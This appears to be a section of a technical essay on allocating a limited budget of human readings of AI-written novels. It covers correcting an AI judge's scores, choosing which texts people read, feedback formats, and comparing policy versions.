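Suppose a developer can pay for 200 readings, each by one person who reads a whole novel and then judges it. At 6.7 hours per reading, that is about 1,340 hours of work. The developer could use the readings to train a reward model, correct an AI judge, choose between finished systems or check for over-optimization.

Training a reward model would be the worst use of the readings. If 40 people read five novels each, each person can compare ten pairs, for a total of 400 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The other three uses depend on averages, such as how good one policy's novels are overall. The 200 readings are enough to estimate an average reasonably well, and the same readings can serve all three uses.

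### Correcting an AI judge's average

An AI judge can score every novel a policy writes, but its average may be too high or too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a few trusted measurements to correct a large number of cheap predictions. For novels, the judge scores N books. People read n others by the same policy, and the judge scores those too. The estimate of the average score that readers would give is

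(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

where f is the judge's score for a book and y is a reader's. The first term is the judge's average over the unread books, and the second is the average human-minus-judge difference on the books that people read.

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 novels an average of 7.8 out of ten. People read another 50 and give them an average of 6.5, while the judge gives those 50 an average of 7.7. The judge's average for the 50 is 1.2 points higher than the readers', so we subtract 1.2 from 7.8 to get a corrected average of 6.6. This is slightly above the readers' 6.5 because the judge's scores suggest that the 50 novels were a little weaker than the 2,000.

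The 50 novels have to be a random sample because their average error is used to estimate the average error on the other 2,000. If the developer gave readers only the novels with the highest scores, the judge would have overrated many of them, and the correction would probably be too large. The 50 must also come from the same version of the policy as the rest. A correction measured in March may be badly wrong by May if training in April has taught the policy to write what the judge overrates.

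Correcting the average doesn't improve the score of any single novel. Subtracting 1.2 from every score changes neither the novels' order nor their advantages in GRPO. A developer can use the method to check whether a policy has improved, but not to get a better reward.

### How many extra readings the judge is worth

If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the judge's scores an adjustable weight λ:

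readers' average + λ × (judge's average on unread books − judge's average on read books)

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. If the judge can score unlimited books, the best λ is the covariance between the judge's scores and readers' scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The variance of the estimate is then (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores and σ² is the variance of readers' scores. Without the judge it would be σ²/n, so n readings with the judge give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) readings without it.

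| Correlation with readers' scores | What 100 readings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 106 |
| 0.42 | 121 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The first two rows roughly match the performance of AI judges on real novels in Yang and Jin's test. If scores follow a bell curve, the tau of 0.152 for GPT-4o's chapter scores corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and NovelCritique's 0.277 corresponds to 0.42. Those figures measure agreement with average Goodreads ratings, which are easier to predict than a single reader's score. Newer judges may do better.

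Disagreement among readers also limits the gain. If one reader's reliability is 0.37, a judge that perfectly predicted what readers agree on would have a correlation of only √0.37 ≈ 0.61 with individual scores, making 100 readings as informative as about 159 without the judge. A correlation of 0.9 would require readers with a reliability of 0.81, far above what studies of fiction have found.

Savings in other fields have also been modest. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13% on summaries and answers to questions. They blamed both the automatic measures and how they had questioned the human evaluators. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at most double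 the value of the human labels. Their experiments saved even less than that limit allows.

With very few readings, using the judge can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few books and errors in λ add noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for bell-curve data, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human readings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of readings. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 readings and 0.14 for 50, so a judge like GPT-4o in Yang and Jin's test would not help with 20. The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow. On a protein dataset with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend estimating λ on one half of the labelled data and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

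### Choosing what people read

A developer can also try to choose the texts whose judgments would improve the system most, which researchers call active selection. One method is to train several reward models and ask people to judge the pairs on which the models disagree. If three models put the chance that readers prefer story A to story B at 20%, 50% and 80%, at least two must be wrong, and a human judgment would help correct them. If all three put it at 50%, readers may be split, and one more judgment would add little.

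*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied this to general requests, including some for writing. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks estimated which answer people would prefer in each possible pair, and the system requested a choice between the two answers on which the estimates varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every 64 choices, instead of collecting all the data first. Earlier studies cited in the paper reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five.

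A larger reward model simulated all the choices in that experiment, so no people took part. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge for its labels. Policies trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of its selected pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset.

The two studies differ on which pairs are best to select. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, choosing the most uncertain pairs raised a policy's average benchmark score by 0.016, while choosing at random raised it by 0.046. Their best new method, which selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other, raised it by 0.127. A clear difference between answers may matter more for DPO than for a reward model, because DPO learns directly from the chosen pairs. For reward models,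 the most uncertain pairs did slightly better than random ones, but the gap was smaller than the researchers count as meaningful.

Evidence from real people is less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd workers' choices between recorded attempts at control tasks, and none of its active methods beat random selection. Even if a tenfold saving carried over to novels, a reward model would need 40,000 hours of reading instead of 400,000, still 30 times this budget.

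With 200 readings, it makes more sense to choose those that help decide which systems are best. If one of four systems is clearly the worst after 30 readings each, nobody needs to read more of its novels. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) suggests starting with ratings to find the contenders, then moving gradually to direct comparisons among them. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) warns that readers who see only the better systems' novels may become stricter.

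### Selected books bias the average

If people read mostly unusual books, a plain average of their scores won't represent the full set. Suppose the main AI judge and a second one disagree about 200 of a policy's 1,000 novels. Readers would score these disputed novels 3 points lower than the main judge does and the other 800 only 0.5 points lower, so the true average difference is −1.0. The developer has people read 40 disputed novels and 10 others. The plain average difference is (40 × −3 + 10 × −0.5) / 50 = −2.5, which would make the policy look much worse than it is.

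The developer can correct this by dividing each difference by the chance of selecting that book. Each disputed novel had a 40 in 200 chance, so it counts for 5 novels. Each of the others had a 10 in 800 chance, so it counts for 80. The weighted average is (40 × 5 × −3 + 10 × 80 × −0.5) / 1,000 = −1.0, which is the correct value. Every novel must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of book that nobody reads.

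*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this weighting with an AI model's predictions. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to measures built from pairs, such as Kendall's tau. Neither method guarantees a more precise estimate. In the example, 10 novels carry 80% of the weight. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points among disputed novels and 0.5 among the rest, the estimate's standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for 50 novels chosen at random. But if the standard deviation is 1.2 in both groups, selection raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.31. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same risk when a model's uncertainty poorly predicts its errors. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès,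 2026) addresses this risk by learning a smoother rule for choosing what to label.

### What to ask each reader

Choosing between two novels takes about 13 hours of reading and yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. Rating one novel takes half as long. If one person reads and ranks five novels, the ranking can hold up to 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 per novel, because there are 120 possible orders. These are upper limits, since much of any answer is noise or personal taste.

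Comparisons are often more consistent than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both from experts making aesthetic judgments. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. The experts also used the rating scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of five. Comparisons avoid that problem, but they don't show whether both works are bad.

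The two formats may also measure different things. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated short AI responses one at a time, and later compared them in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) finds that a mixture of ratings and comparisons can be more accurate than either alone for the same budget.

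Written critiques give much more information than a score. A reader can point out that the middle drags or that a death in chapter 9 has no effect, and a policy could use those comments to revise. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise write only after seeing such comments. But critiques are hard to average, and readers may explain their reactions badly.

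For short texts, a developer has to weigh these formats against each other because answering takes up a good share of the reader's time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a rating took about 10 seconds, including reading the caption. For a novel, reading takes nearly all the time. Half an hour of questions adds only about 7%, so the developer should ask for a rating, a ranking against the reader's other books and a critique.

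### More readers or more books

For an average over a policy's novels, it is usually better to have one reader per book and more books. With T and E again as the variances of agreed differences and personal deviations, R readings with k readers per book give an average with variance

(kT + E) / R

Reaching a given precision takes the fewest readings when each book has one reader (k = 1). With a reliability of 0.37, four readers per book would take more than twice as many readings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same for documents far shorter than novels. Rankings of systems were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

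Some questions do need several readers per book. A trustworthy score for one novel, for example, could take 16. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that adding texts helped most when counting wins between two models, while adding raters helped most when measuring each model's average error against human judgments. Each reader's habits carry over from one book to the next, so 200 readings by 40 people provide less evidence than 200 readings by 200 people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

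### One way to spend the 200 readings

Suppose the developer has trained a policy against an AI judge and saved three versions along the way. Including the policy before training, there are four versions to compare. The judge scores several thousand novels from each version, and all but the last 20 human readings go to random samples of those novels.

| Readings | Who reads what | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
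| 0 | – | Training a reward model |
| 120 | 30 people each read one novel from each of the four versions | Correcting the judge and checking for over-optimization |
| 60 | 30 new people each read one novel from each of the two versions still in contention | Choosing between them |
| 20 | New people read novels on which an earlier reader and the judge disagreed most | Finding the judge's faults |

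In the first round, the versions are read in random order, and everyone reads all four, so a strict reader lowers every version's average equally. If the readers' average fell while the judge's rose, that would be a sign of over-optimization. Comparing the readers' scores with the judge's also shows how well they correlate, and so how much weight to give the judge's scores.

The second round concentrates readings on the leading versions, because the choice between them is still open. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.39 after the first round and 0.27 after the second. Spreading all 180 readings evenly over the four versions would give 0.32. Adding a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with readers' scores would reduce the 0.27 to about 0.22. The developer could then reliably detect a difference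 of roughly half a point on a ten-point scale, but detecting smaller differences would require more readings. The leading versions may have been lucky in the first round, so only the new readers' scores give a fair estimate of how good they are.

The developer leaves the last 20 readings out of every average because they cover books chosen for being unusual. Each new reader judges the novel without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the judge rated a book highly but both readers find it tedious, the judge is probably wrong, and the two critiques can suggest a criterion to add before the next training run. If the new reader enjoys it, the first reader's disagreement with the judge may have been a matter of taste.
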